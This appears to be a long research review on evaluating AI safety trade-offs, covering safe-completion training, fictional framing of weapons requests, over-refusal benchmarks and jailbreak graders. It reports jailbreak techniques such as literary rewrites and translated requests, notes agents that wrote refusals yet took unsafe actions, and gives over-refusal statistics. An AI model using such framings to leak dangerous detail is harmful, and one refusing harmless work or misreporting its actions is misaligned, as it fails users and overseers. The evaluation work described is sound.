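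The sample contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and each model answered each prompt four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity, a category that includes weapons and computer crime, and the rest involved sexual content, hate or sensitive information. A reasoning model judged each answer safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The researchers report helpfulness only for safe answers. They ran a separate test on 620 prompts about biological risk and asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

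| Result of safe-completion training | Controlled pair | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Better | 9 percentage points better |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same overall | 10 percentage points better |
| Helpfulness of safe answers | Better, by more than 1 point on malicious prompts | Better for every type of intent |
| Safety on biology prompts | About the same | Substantially better |
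| Answers that people rated safe | 90%, compared with 87% | 90%, compared with 85% |
| Comparisons in which people found the answer more helpful | 53%, compared with 30% | 56%, compared with 32% |

The controlled pair is better evidence about the training method, because o3 and GPT-5 also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Some of GPT-5's 9- and 10-point gains may come from its greater general ability. In the controlled pair, safety improved mainly on dual-use prompts, where Yuan and colleagues expected the method to help. Safety did not improve on the biology prompts, although helpfulness on them rose by about half a point. Safety got slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity.

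The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model could gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively. On the four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a reply that educates the user about safety scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives scores 3. An answer that partly fulfils the request also scores 3, so giving a novelist most of a chapter could score the same as giving only a list of alternatives.

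Yuan and colleagues also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were, since naming a forbidden ingredient is less harmful than explaining the whole process. Another reasoning model rated the severity without seeing OpenAI's policy. On the biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, and a smaller share of them were moderately or highly harmful. Its overall rate of such answers must therefore have fallen to less than about a third of o3's. The share didn't fall merely because GPT-5 added many trivial failures to the same number of serious ones. Severity also fell in the controlled pair, and Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures on malicious illicit prompts were probably mild. That would fit the reward, which penalises a small leak less than a full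 procedure.

Human reviewers provided some check on the automatic grading. Three to five of them assessed each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them. OpenAI didn't show them its policy, so they used their own judgment of safety. In the controlled pair, they gave the lowest safety rating to 33% fewer answers from the safe-completion model than from the other model. They gave that rating to 50% fewer answers from GPT-5 than from o3. They also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when asked which answer best balanced help and safety. But OpenAI recruited the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and people without technical training may miss a usable step in a character's dialogue, as a judge model may.

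OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports mixed results for the faster model in the GPT-5 family compared with GPT-4o. The new model did significantly better on requests about violent and non-violent wrongdoing, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training. It did significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content, though OpenAI's researchers found the sexual content failures to be mild.

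Safe completion made little visible difference against known jailbreaks. On requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5's reasoning model avoided unsafe answers 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for o3. GPT-5's faster model scored 93.4%, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o. Because o3 was already close to 100%, the test could measure little improvement over it.

None of these results isolates the effect of fictional framing. The ChatGPT sample may well contain requests from novelists, but Yuan and colleagues sorted the prompts by intent and subject, not by framing. Someone with access to the controlled pair could measure the effect with fairly little effort by giving both models the same dangerous requests directly and inside stories, along with requests for harmless stories, and comparing how much dangerous detail each model gives and how many of the stories it writes.

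### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI still uses the approach. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure. It also applies the idea to agents, checking their actions as well as their final replies. Despite its name, the rate counts any response the policy allows, including a bare refusal. OpenAI reports helpfulness on legitimate requests separately, and readers need both measures to tell whether a model is completing requests safely or just declining them.

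OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so it still judges users as well as outputs. This seems sensible when the company has evidence from outside the current message, but a novelist it flags by mistake will probably get fewer safe completions and more refusals.

*OpenSafeIntent*, an outside study, tested 20 models, including another successor, GPT-5.4. It scored them by multiplying safety, counted as either 0 or 1, by helpfulness. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, but that was only 0.56 out of 1. The researchers also showed each model the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it seems to have learned the policy better than it applies it while writing. The study also found that high-level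 answers can be unsafe even when they leave out the steps.

### Constructive and outcome-based training

*Oyster-I* (2025) proposes an alternative to bare refusal for a different reason. It focuses mainly on people in psychological distress, such as someone who mentions harming themselves. If a chatbot just refuses, that person may ask again, get worse or go to a more dangerous service. The study's method, *constructive safety alignment*, trains a model to anticipate how users will react and guide them towards a safe outcome. The resulting model came close to GPT-5 on the study's own test of constructive engagement, and to OpenAI's o1 in resisting a set of jailbreaks.

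Someone in distress and a novelist both benefit when the model responds to what they need. But the possibility that a refusal may send the user elsewhere is a weaker argument against refusing weapons requests than against refusing someone in distress. If someone who wants a procedure leaves because the chatbot won't provide it, the refusal has worked, unless another service will provide it.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which steers the model's hidden states so that refusals contain explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. A developer might prefer this for CBRN requests, since the model wouldn't start answering any it previously refused. That also means the method wouldn't help a novelist whose harmless scene the model already refuses to write.

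Wu, Quan and colleagues trained models to reason about what would happen if someone used the answer, an approach similar to rewarding safe content. Besides the mismatched requests described earlier, they tested harmful requests disguised by persuasive wording. Their training cut the share that Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled from 72.8% to 35.3%, and the share that a Mistral model fulfilled from 92.8% to 23.0%. General safety reasoning reduced these shares to 42.2% and 25.7%, and the margins of error are large enough that it is uncertain whether reasoning about consequences helped more.

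Instructing Qwen2.5-7B to consider consequences, without retraining it, lowered the rate further, to 27.0%. But the instruction also reduced the share of harmless requests with alarming wording that the model answered from 65.6% to 50.0%, whereas the retrained model answered 70.6%. This gives developers who can retrain a model a reason to do so, though retraining also increased over-refusal on the study's own mismatched requests.

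*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that safety reasoning often just justifies a decision the model was going to make anyway. In four open models, the chain of thought seldom explored a harmful interpretation of a harmful request, and when the reasoning did become harmful, the answer usually did too. Kim and Kumar therefore rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its chain of thought and, separately, for giving a safe final answer.

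At first, they applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output. The chain of thought became increasingly harmful, even on harmless requests, where the answers also became less helpful. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to the part of the text it was meant for. Their finished model has 1.5 billion weights, and they report that it has the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its type and size.

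Kim and Kumar's method is riskier for weapons than for most subjects because a chain of thought that explores a harmful request can contain the detail the model is supposed to withhold. A developer would have to hide that chain of thought from users. For harmful requests, the reward for the final answer depends only on safety, so a one-line refusal can earn the maximum. The training may help a model tell dangerous story requests from harmless ones, but it doesn't teach the model to write the requested story without the dangerous detail.

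### What other developers report

Anthropic appears to have taken a similar approach before OpenAI published its method. According to Yuan and colleagues, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, from February 2025, describes preferring responses that comply with policy and are more helpful to the user. Comparing responses this way can reward a safe partial answer over a refusal, though Anthropic didn't use an explicit formula to combine compliance and helpfulness.

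*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests that a model's size affects how well it can balance safety with helpfulness. Beam's developers trained a teacher model for safety on a mixture of single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks involving tools, with a judge that scored replies to both harmful and harmless requests. When they increased the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion weights in early versions, keeping the data and method the same, over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%. Yuan and colleagues similarly think safe completion suits stronger models particularly well. A small model may lack the skill to write around a missing procedure, which leaves it able only to refuse or to reveal the dangerous detail.

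The closest published example to the novelist's request involves Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares the model's replies to a harmful request in a fictional framing before and after safety reinforcement learning. After the training, the model gave no harmful advice but still tried to do what the user had asked rather than refusing outright. This is the kind of reply that safe-completion training is supposed to produce, although the request didn't involve a weapon and a single example can't show how often the model replies this way.

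## Testing whether safety survives a change of wording

Testers need more than one reply to learn how often a model keeps weapons detail out of its stories and whether the fictional framing changes its answers. They can put the same request to the model in several wordings and compare the replies.

### Matched requests

A matched-request test changes the framing of a request while keeping the information sought the same. Testers write a direct request, then rewrite it as a scene, a hypothetical or a history question that would need the same instructive detail for a full answer. They send every version to the model and compare how often each framing gets an unsafe answer. If the stories in a test set were mostly about burglary and the direct requests mostly about pathogens, a difference in unsafe answers might be due to the topic rather than the fictional framing.

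Matching also makes a small test more informative, because testers can compare the two answers to each request. Suppose a model receives 200 dangerous requests, each asked directly and inside a story. It answers 185 safely both ways, 3 unsafely both ways, 10 unsafely only in the story, and 2 unsafely only when asked directly. The unsafe-answer rate is 2.5% for direct requests and 6.5% for stories.

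Only the 12 requests with different outcomes help to show whether the story matters. If it didn't, each of them would be equally likely to fail either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, of which 66 give ten heads, 12 give eleven and 1 gives twelve. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.039.

A difference of this size would therefore arise by luck about 4% of the time, which is fairly good evidence from only 12 requests.

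Poor rewriting can make the comparison misleading. If the story version asks for less detail than the direct one, the model will look safer inside stories than it is. Stories also call for longer answers, which leave more room for harmful detail. In *OpenSafeIntent*, a language model and then four people checked whether the versions of each request still concerned the same task. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) had three native Korean speakers review requests written in six wordings.

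A model may also give a safe answer only because it didn't understand the request, as happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo received unusually formatted inputs. To account for this, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, sent each prompt to a model twice. In one pass, the model had to state the request's action, object and goal. In the other, it replied as an ordinary assistant. The researchers compared the replies to two wordings only if the model had understood both.

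One study tested 25 models on 120 harmful aims, each in four wordings. When a wording added more specific context, refusals fell by 17.5 percentage points and unsafe help rose by 10.7 points, although the models had understood the request either way. Better understanding may still explain part of the change, because refusals fell by only 6.4 points in a smaller set of request pairs where the model had recovered every element of both requests.

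The study's eight risk categories did not include weapons, and its prompts deliberately avoided asking for working procedures. The automatic labels were also rough. On a sample with extra borderline cases, they matched human labels about 77% of the time, both on whether a reply was a refusal and on whether it gave unsafe help.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose testers write each request in three versions, and the model answers 90% of the requests safely in each version. The average is 90%, but the share of requests answered safely in all three versions could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the same tenth of the requests fails in every version, 70% if a different tenth fails in each version with no overlap, and 72.9% (0.9³) if the failures are independent.

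As testers add versions of each request, the possible range widens for the share of requests that are safe in every version. If each of n versions is safe with probability p, that share is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. With ten versions at 90%, it could be anything from 0% to 90%, and it would be about 35% if the failures were independent.

Someone who wants a weapons procedure can try several wordings and needs only one unsafe answer, so the share of requests handled safely under every wording reflects the real risk better than the average safety rate does. OpenAI applies a similar standard when it tests GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation: the model passes a set of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist all of 100 attempts only about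 37% of the time. Attackers who learn from each reply could succeed more often.

Kim's study illustrates how much a single wording can miss. It tested three Qwen3 models on 52 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one. The models worked as agents, meaning they could act through software tools, which were simulated here and did jobs such as opening files and posting messages. The smallest model took no unsafe actions under the plain wording but took some under each of the five other wordings, so a tester who used only the plain wording would have given it a perfect score.

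In a follow-up experiment with four wordings, the largest model acted unsafely at least once on 12 of the 52 tasks under one wording, and on nine more under at least one of the other three. Some of those nine may have come from the extra attempts rather than the variety, since four wordings gave the model four times as many chances to fail. Testers could settle this by using one wording for the same total number of attempts, which Kim leaves for later work. In the main experiment, the models also received a label naming the wording, so its results don't isolate the effect of the words.

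Without tools, the same models gave no unsafe answers under any wording. This is weak evidence of safety, because the scoring program searched for typical phrases of compliance and refusal and did not assess the content of the answers. With tools, a model sometimes wrote a refusal but still carried out the unsafe action, so testers have to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

### One task, three stated intents

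*OpenSafeIntent* is the most detailed matched test of the middle ground between refusing and complying. It contains 805 prompts in 115 sets, each built around one task. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The researchers tested 20 models.

The benchmark varies the user's stated intent, but not whether the request is fictional. It can show how stable a model's judgment is near the boundary, but not how much a fictional framing would change that judgment. Testing this would require keeping the intent constant and varying the framing.

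GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, were safe about equally often on average, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of a task. Its failures were evidently concentrated in fewer tasks than Llama's. A developer could look for the cause of concentrated failures in those tasks. Scattered failures suggest that the model's behaviour depends on smaller differences between prompts.

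#### Paraphrases

The researchers compared each model's answers across the five wordings of every dual-use request, all with the same meaning and ambiguity. On average, models answered safely in every wording for 53.24% of requests, unsafely in every wording for 21.39%, and safely in only some wordings for 25.37%. For about a quarter of the requests, a tester who used just one wording would have passed or failed the model depending on which one they picked.

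These figures also show that failures cluster. A mixed set has between one and four unsafe answers out of five, so the overall share of safe answers is between about 58% and 74%. If failures had been independent, at most about 21% of the sets would have been safe throughout (0.735⁵ ≈ 0.21). The actual share was more than twice that. Some models answer most requests unsafely, and some requests probably draw unsafe answers in nearly any wording.

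A good test needs many different requests as well as several wordings of each, because a model's answers to different wordings of the same request tend to agree. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 unrelated requests, testers can be about 95% confident that its unsafe-answer rate on requests of that kind is below 1%. They can be much less confident of this if the 300 prompts are 60 requests in five wordings each.

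Chance alone may explain some of the mixed sets. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. The researchers left this randomness on for the models they reached through companies' interfaces. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured this variation in responses to harmless prompts that six models had refused once. When Jordan sent those prompts four more times, between 1.9% and 15.0% of them, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers. The share rose above 20% for every model under a more permissive rule for counting disputed replies. To separate wording from chance, a tester should send each version several times and check whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats.

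Safe answers can still differ in usefulness. Across wordings of the same request, GPT-5.4's scores for safe helpfulness typically differed by 0.27 out of 1, but by only 0.08 among safe answers alone, so most of its variation came from some answers being unsafe. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.32 and 0.23, so its safe answers still varied considerably. A novelist using such a model might get a full scene or a thin one depending on how they phrased the request, with nothing dangerous in either.

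#### General answers and recast tasks

Keeping an answer to a dual-use request general may not be enough to make it safe. In the study, the researchers sorted answers to such requests by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were very rare. General answers on the risky topic made up 22% of the total and were unsafe 58.14% of the time, compared with 52.06% for direct answers to the original question.

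Models gave unsafe answers much less often, only 18.65% of the time, when they recast the request as a safer task and gave concrete help with it. The researchers suggest that a general answer can keep the question's risky purpose and still reveal how something works or where it is weak.

The models were not told which way to answer, which limits what we can conclude from these percentages. They may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest requests, in which case recasting would have failed more often on those requests too. Researchers could check by instructing a model to answer each request both ways. The finding also doesn't mean a history of a weapons programme is unsafe. The dual-use requests were for help with a task, and a general answer to such a request can still point the user in a useful direction.

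For the chapter about Dunn, a general answer would have him explain in broad terms how his device works, while a recast answer would cover only the landlord and the time left.

#### Detection and execution failures

To classify unsafe answers to dual-use requests, the researchers asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate, without showing it its earlier answer. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they counted a *detection failure*, because it hadn't identified a need for limits. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they counted an *execution failure*, because it could identify a suitable response but hadn't given one.

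Detection and execution failures were both common, and models with similar safety rates often had different proportions of the two. GPT-5.4's failures were more often in execution, which fits the evidence from hidden states that a model can detect harm and still answer. A model that mostly fails at detection probably needs more training examples near the boundary. Those examples may do little for a model that fails at execution, which needs training that rewards it based on what it writes.

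This method probably overstates execution failures, because asking a model how much help to give may alert it to a risk it hadn't detected on its own. With an open-weight model, researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the harm signal while the model writes its original answer. For fiction, they could also ask how much help to give with both the story and the direct version of a request. If the model calls for limits on the direct version but not on the story, the framing kept it from detecting the danger.

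#### Weapons and hazardous agents

Physical harm and weapons was one of the two subject areas where models were most often safe across a whole set, and hazardous agents was one of the two weakest. Hazardous agents covers poisons, toxic chemicals, contamination and biological agents, so it is closer to chemical and biological weapons than the physical harm and weapons category, which also includes threats, sabotage and intimidation. A developer who saw only the weapons score could be falsely reassured. The ranking is rough, though, because the 115 sets are divided among seven areas, which leaves only about 16 per area on average.

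Models were safest on requests for plans and procedures, and considerably less safe on requests for explanations and troubleshooting. The researchers think models are worse at recognizing danger in indirect help, such as an account of how something fails. Testers who use story requests should therefore include scenes in which a character explains or repairs a device.

#### The grader

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own. To check its grades, four computer science undergraduates scored a Llama model's answers to 120 prompts. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the grader's scores were 0.08 below the students' average for both benign and malicious prompts, but 0.71 below for dual-use prompts. The grader was therefore least reliable on the requests that produced most of the study's main findings, and the true rates of unsafe answers may be higher than the published ones.

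The students were not weapons or biology experts, and may have overrated answers that sounded alarming. The check also covered only one model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the grader was equally lenient with all 20, and small differences between models therefore mean little. The gap between 58% and 19% is probably too large for a general grading bias to explain, unless the grader was much more lenient with recast answers than with the others.

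### Results for fiction and stated purposes

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of unsafe answers across 31 models rose from 3.84% on direct requests to 55.75% on literary rewrites of the same requests. The benchmark counts each answer as unsafe or not, so a vague hint would count the same as a complete procedure. The increase therefore doesn't show how much instructive detail the models gave.

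Little of the test data that companies publish with their models measures fictional framings separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra groups its fixed set of jailbreaks by subject, as biological, violent or cybersecurity risks. It gives no separate result for stories, so readers can't tell whether a biological request framed as part of a novel gets a less safe answer than the same request asked directly. If some of the jailbreaks use fictional framings, OpenAI could test the direct version of each request too and report the rate of safe answers for both.

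The design of such tests also affects how well a new model appears to do. OpenAI used other models to write jailbreaks specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so, as it points out, those earlier models are almost bound to score badly. To test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not helped produce Astra's training data. For fiction, testers could keep some prompt writers, as well as some genres, out of the training data.

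OpenAI's other main safety test uses real conversations chosen because existing models had not handled them well, so its failure rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI runs both tests on the model without the filters that protect the released product. The tests are therefore a fair measure of the model's training, but they don't show what a user could obtain from the product.

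*CyberDualEval* (2026) suggests that the same framing can affect two models in opposite ways. It gave five models 50 computer security tasks, with and without a line of realistic context about why the user wanted help. Three of the models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without the context, but the context reduced the share of legitimate tasks it completed from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the context reduced the share of risky requests it refused from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

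Averaging over all five models would have made both changes look small, and counting only unsafe answers would have missed the change in Opus 5.5. These tasks did not involve novels or weapons, but a fictional framing could have similarly mixed effects, making one model more likely to comply and another more likely to refuse.

### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, testers send requests that the model should answer and count how many it refuses.

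The best-known collection is *XSTest* (2023), whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones on the surface. One early Llama 2 model, for example, replied that a question about how to blow up a balloon was "not meaningful". OR-Bench (2024) is larger and covers ten sensitive categories. Its grading method separates direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses OR-Bench and counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal. Counting indirect refusals matters for fiction because a model may turn down a scene without saying that it can't write it.

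The older tests are largely too easy for newer models. In August 2026, Jordan sent harmless prompts from several public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two judge models from other companies classified each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only if both classified it as one.

| Collection | Harmless prompts | Lowest refusal rate among the six models | Highest |
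|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject, a newer collection | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

A developer who reported only XSTest results could say that any of these models almost never over-refuses, even though the same model might refuse a third of the prompts in a harder collection. None of these percentages estimates how often ordinary users get a needless refusal, since people or programs chose the prompts in the harder collections because models tend to refuse them.

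Jordan also found that counting refusals by their opening words gives the wrong totals. Across all 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. It gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tended to refuse more conversationally. A program that searches for apologies would have similar trouble with a chapter that begins with a disclaimer.

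#### Refusals by the model and by its filters

The percentages in the table cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves, but a block by a company's classifier looks much the same to the user. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the harmless prompts, the lowest rate of the six models. Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4%, so it accounted for almost three-quarters of the needless refusals.

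Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and Jordan's figures for the model's own replies agree. But a user who sent the same prompts would have been refused on nearly a quarter of them, counting those the classifier blocked. Developers need both the model's own refusal rate and the combined rate, because retraining the model would not fix the classifier's mistakes.

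Over-refusal figures should also be reported with a safety figure. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Someone who read only the first result would think the model had improved with no loss of safety. OpenAI avoids this problem for Astra by plotting both measures on one chart.

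#### How much of the need a reply meets

Counting refusals misses replies that are polite and safe but of little use. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much of the information a user needed each reply contained. They gave a harmless purpose to each of 398 requests that sounded harmful. For each request, they listed about 18 pieces of information that would serve that purpose, leaving out anything that might help someone cause harm. A judge model checked each reply against the list.

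The first replies of 14 models covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. When the request itself stated the harmless purpose, they covered between 25.1% and 72.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models withheld information because they misread the user's intent. That is probably part of the reason, but a request without a stated purpose also gives a model less information about what the user needs.

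The study also extended the conversations, with simulated users explaining themselves over several messages. The models supplied more of the checklist, and their harm scores also rose, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so having more replies was likely to raise the scores somewhat. The result still supports testing for both errors throughout a conversation, because a novelist's request may become clearer or more dangerous after several messages.

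Testers could adapt the checklist to fiction fairly easily. For a scene in which someone assembles a weapon, it might cover whether the model wrote the whole scene, kept the character's voice, built tension and followed the user's plot. No item should require instructive detail. A reply that offers three plot suggestions and no scene would score badly, even though many refusal graders would pass it.

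#### Harmless fiction as a control

Collections such as XSTest consist mostly of short questions, so a model can do well on them and still refuse harmless stories. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests how well AI tools help design interactive stories, found such refusals incidentally. Claude Fable 5 failed to answer four of the benchmark's harmless creative prompts because a safety filter labelled them as prohibited cybersecurity content, and repeated attempts gave the same result. OpenAI's image model GPT Image 2 also refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital.

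The four prompts show a kind of mistake that a test made up of questions would miss, though they are too few to establish a rate and none involved weapons. A test of weapons fiction therefore needs, like the training data, matched harmless stories such as a gas attack seen from a trench or a bomb-disposal officer's last day at work. The harmless stories must not need any detail that the policy restricts, or a grader might record a correct safe completion as an evasion.

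With these controls, testers can interpret a change in the refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests when they are direct and 95% when they are part of a story. If it refuses 3% of harmless requests in both forms, it is distinguishing well between dangerous and harmless stories. If its refusals of harmless requests rise from 3% to 40% in stories, much of the apparent safety gain comes from refusing fiction whether or not it is dangerous.

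## Grading how much practical help an answer gives

Even a carefully matched test can mislead if the answers are graded badly. Suppose a model gives two replies to a dangerous request. One opens with an apology and a legal warning, then sets out the steps. The other is the chapter about Dunn, which stays in character throughout and contains no usable steps. A program that searches for refusal phrases would wrongly mark the first reply safe and the second unsafe.

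Researchers have often graded answers with programs that search for refusal phrases, because these cost little to run and their results are easy to reproduce. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked one against human judgment. Five paid labellers rated how fully 1,361 answers met a forbidden request, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The program's score differed from the human rating by 0.58 on average, mostly because it overstated the harm of answers that contained neither a refusal nor useful information.

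Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an extreme case of grading methods disagreeing. They sent 50 harmful requests to each of three small open-weight models and graded the answers in three ways, including a phrase search and a judge model with a detailed rubric. When they translated the requests into less common languages, the phrase search counted 96.0% of the attempts as successful, while the judge model counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

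The graders also gave different results when the researchers put the same requests inside a fictional scenario. The phrase search counted 66% of the answers as unsafe, the judge model counted 37%, and a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so they couldn't tell which grader was most accurate. How much the fictional framing appears to have weakened the models therefore depends heavily on which grader is used.

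### What a grade can record

Refusal detection is still useful for measuring over-refusal, because a developer needs to know whether a novelist who asked for a scene got one. Graders need to look at what the answer contains to measure how dangerous it is.

The simplest grade is a yes-or-no label for whether the answer breaks the safety policy. *DoubtProbe* (2026) tells its human labellers to judge an answer's substance and ignore its tone, and the judge in Synthetic Persona Pretraining gets similar instructions. A labeller who followed *DoubtProbe*'s instructions would grade both replies in the opening example correctly.

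*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) tested ten models on weapons requests and mainly measured the share of unsafe answers. This makes models easy to compare but, as with the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, doesn't show how much each answer gave away. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses more categories, separating refusals, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text, but it still counts an attempt to fulfil a harmful request as harmful compliance even if the answer helps very little.

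A severity scale can separate a hint from a procedure if it measures how much practical help an answer gives. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers used five levels, from an explained refusal at level 1 to full compliance at level 5, and counted level 3 and above as harmful. Level 4 includes answers that largely comply but add a disclaimer or present the content as fictional. This scale measures how willingly the model complied, so labellers could give a high score to instructions that wouldn't work. It would also rate a weapons procedure as slightly less severe if it appeared in a story, although a reader could still use it.

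#### The StrongREJECT formula

Souly and colleagues' grader, StrongREJECT, measures how specific and convincing an answer is. A judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then gives two ratings from 1 to 5. After rescaling each rating to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If s and c are the original ratings, this is the same as (1 − refused) × (s + c − 2) / 8. The rescaling is easy to overlook, and Nguyen and colleagues note that an earlier account of their own experiments left it out of the equation. Without it, a useless answer that didn't refuse would score 1 instead of 0.

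The answer with the procedure, rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, scores 0.875. If the judge gives the chapter about Dunn 1 for specificity because it contains no steps, and 5 for convincingness because it is well written, the chapter scores 0.5, more than half as much. If the judge also mistakes details about the landlord for technical detail and raises specificity to 2, the score becomes 0.625, above the 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues treated as a successful jailbreak. Multiplying the two rescaled ratings would give the chapter 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

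The refusal term can cause the opposite mistake. If the judge treats an opening apology as a refusal, the answer scores zero even if it goes on to give steps. A developer using the formula should tell the judge to read the whole answer before deciding whether the model refused.

StrongREJECT's scores differed from the human labellers' scores by 0.077 on average, much less than the phrase search's did. But its error was 0.196 on answers that people considered at least partly harmful, which matter most for weapons. Its test requests also had no separate category for CBRN weapons.

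Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make answers worse. They tested the jailbreaks on a model without refusal training, which would have answered anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Answer quality fell in both tests. This helps explain why refusal counts had made many jailbreaks look more dangerous than they were.

#### What newer graders do

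StrongREJECT is still in use, but some newer graders break a request into parts. JADES, for example, divides it into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences relevant to each one, and adds up the scores. This should suit fiction, because usable details add to the score even when they appear in dialogue, and atmosphere doesn't affect it. The drawback for weapons is that this method requires a list of everything a complete answer needs, which is itself sensitive.

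*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on the same human-labelled answers, using the same judge model for the five that needed one. On 400 answers, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5%, and HarmBench, a specially trained classifier, 88.3%. Graders that used a single overall verdict from a judge model agreed less often.

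Accuracy can be misleading when few answers are harmful. In Mu's second test, people labelled 73 of 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, so a grader that called every answer safe would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench, one of the single-verdict graders, was right 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the answers it flagged were false alarms. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set of answers, which its developers had also introduced, but it came first on the second set too.

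### Grading the chain of thought

*HarmThoughts*, published in April 2026, grades a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. Two of its 16 labels are directly relevant to fiction. "Constraint reframing" marks sentences that present a harmful request as acceptable, for example by treating it as fictional, hypothetical or educational. "Performative safety" marks disclaimers or warnings that accompany harmful content.

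The dataset contains 56,931 sentences from 1,018 chains of thought by four open-weight models. Eight people labelled 691 of the sentences and agreed fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset, using some of their labels as examples. It labelled 660 sentences as constraint reframing and 678 as performative safety, together about 2.4% of the total, and 39% as supplying harmful technical knowledge.

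In about 70% of the reasoning chains that reached harmful content, the five sentences before that content contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse. A monitor that checks only for fictional excuses would therefore miss most of the harmful reasoning in this dataset. The researchers selected chains already labelled harmful or partly harmful, so this percentage doesn't show how often models reason this way in ordinary use.

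Detectors had trouble assigning the 16 individual labels. The researchers measured them by F1, weighting all labels equally. F1 falls from a perfect 1 when a detector misses sentences or flags the wrong ones. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.56, and a small Llama model fine-tuned on the dataset scored 0.64. Detectors that read hidden states scored between 0.70 and about 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful from safe sentences, but between 0.25 and 0.50 with all 16 labels.

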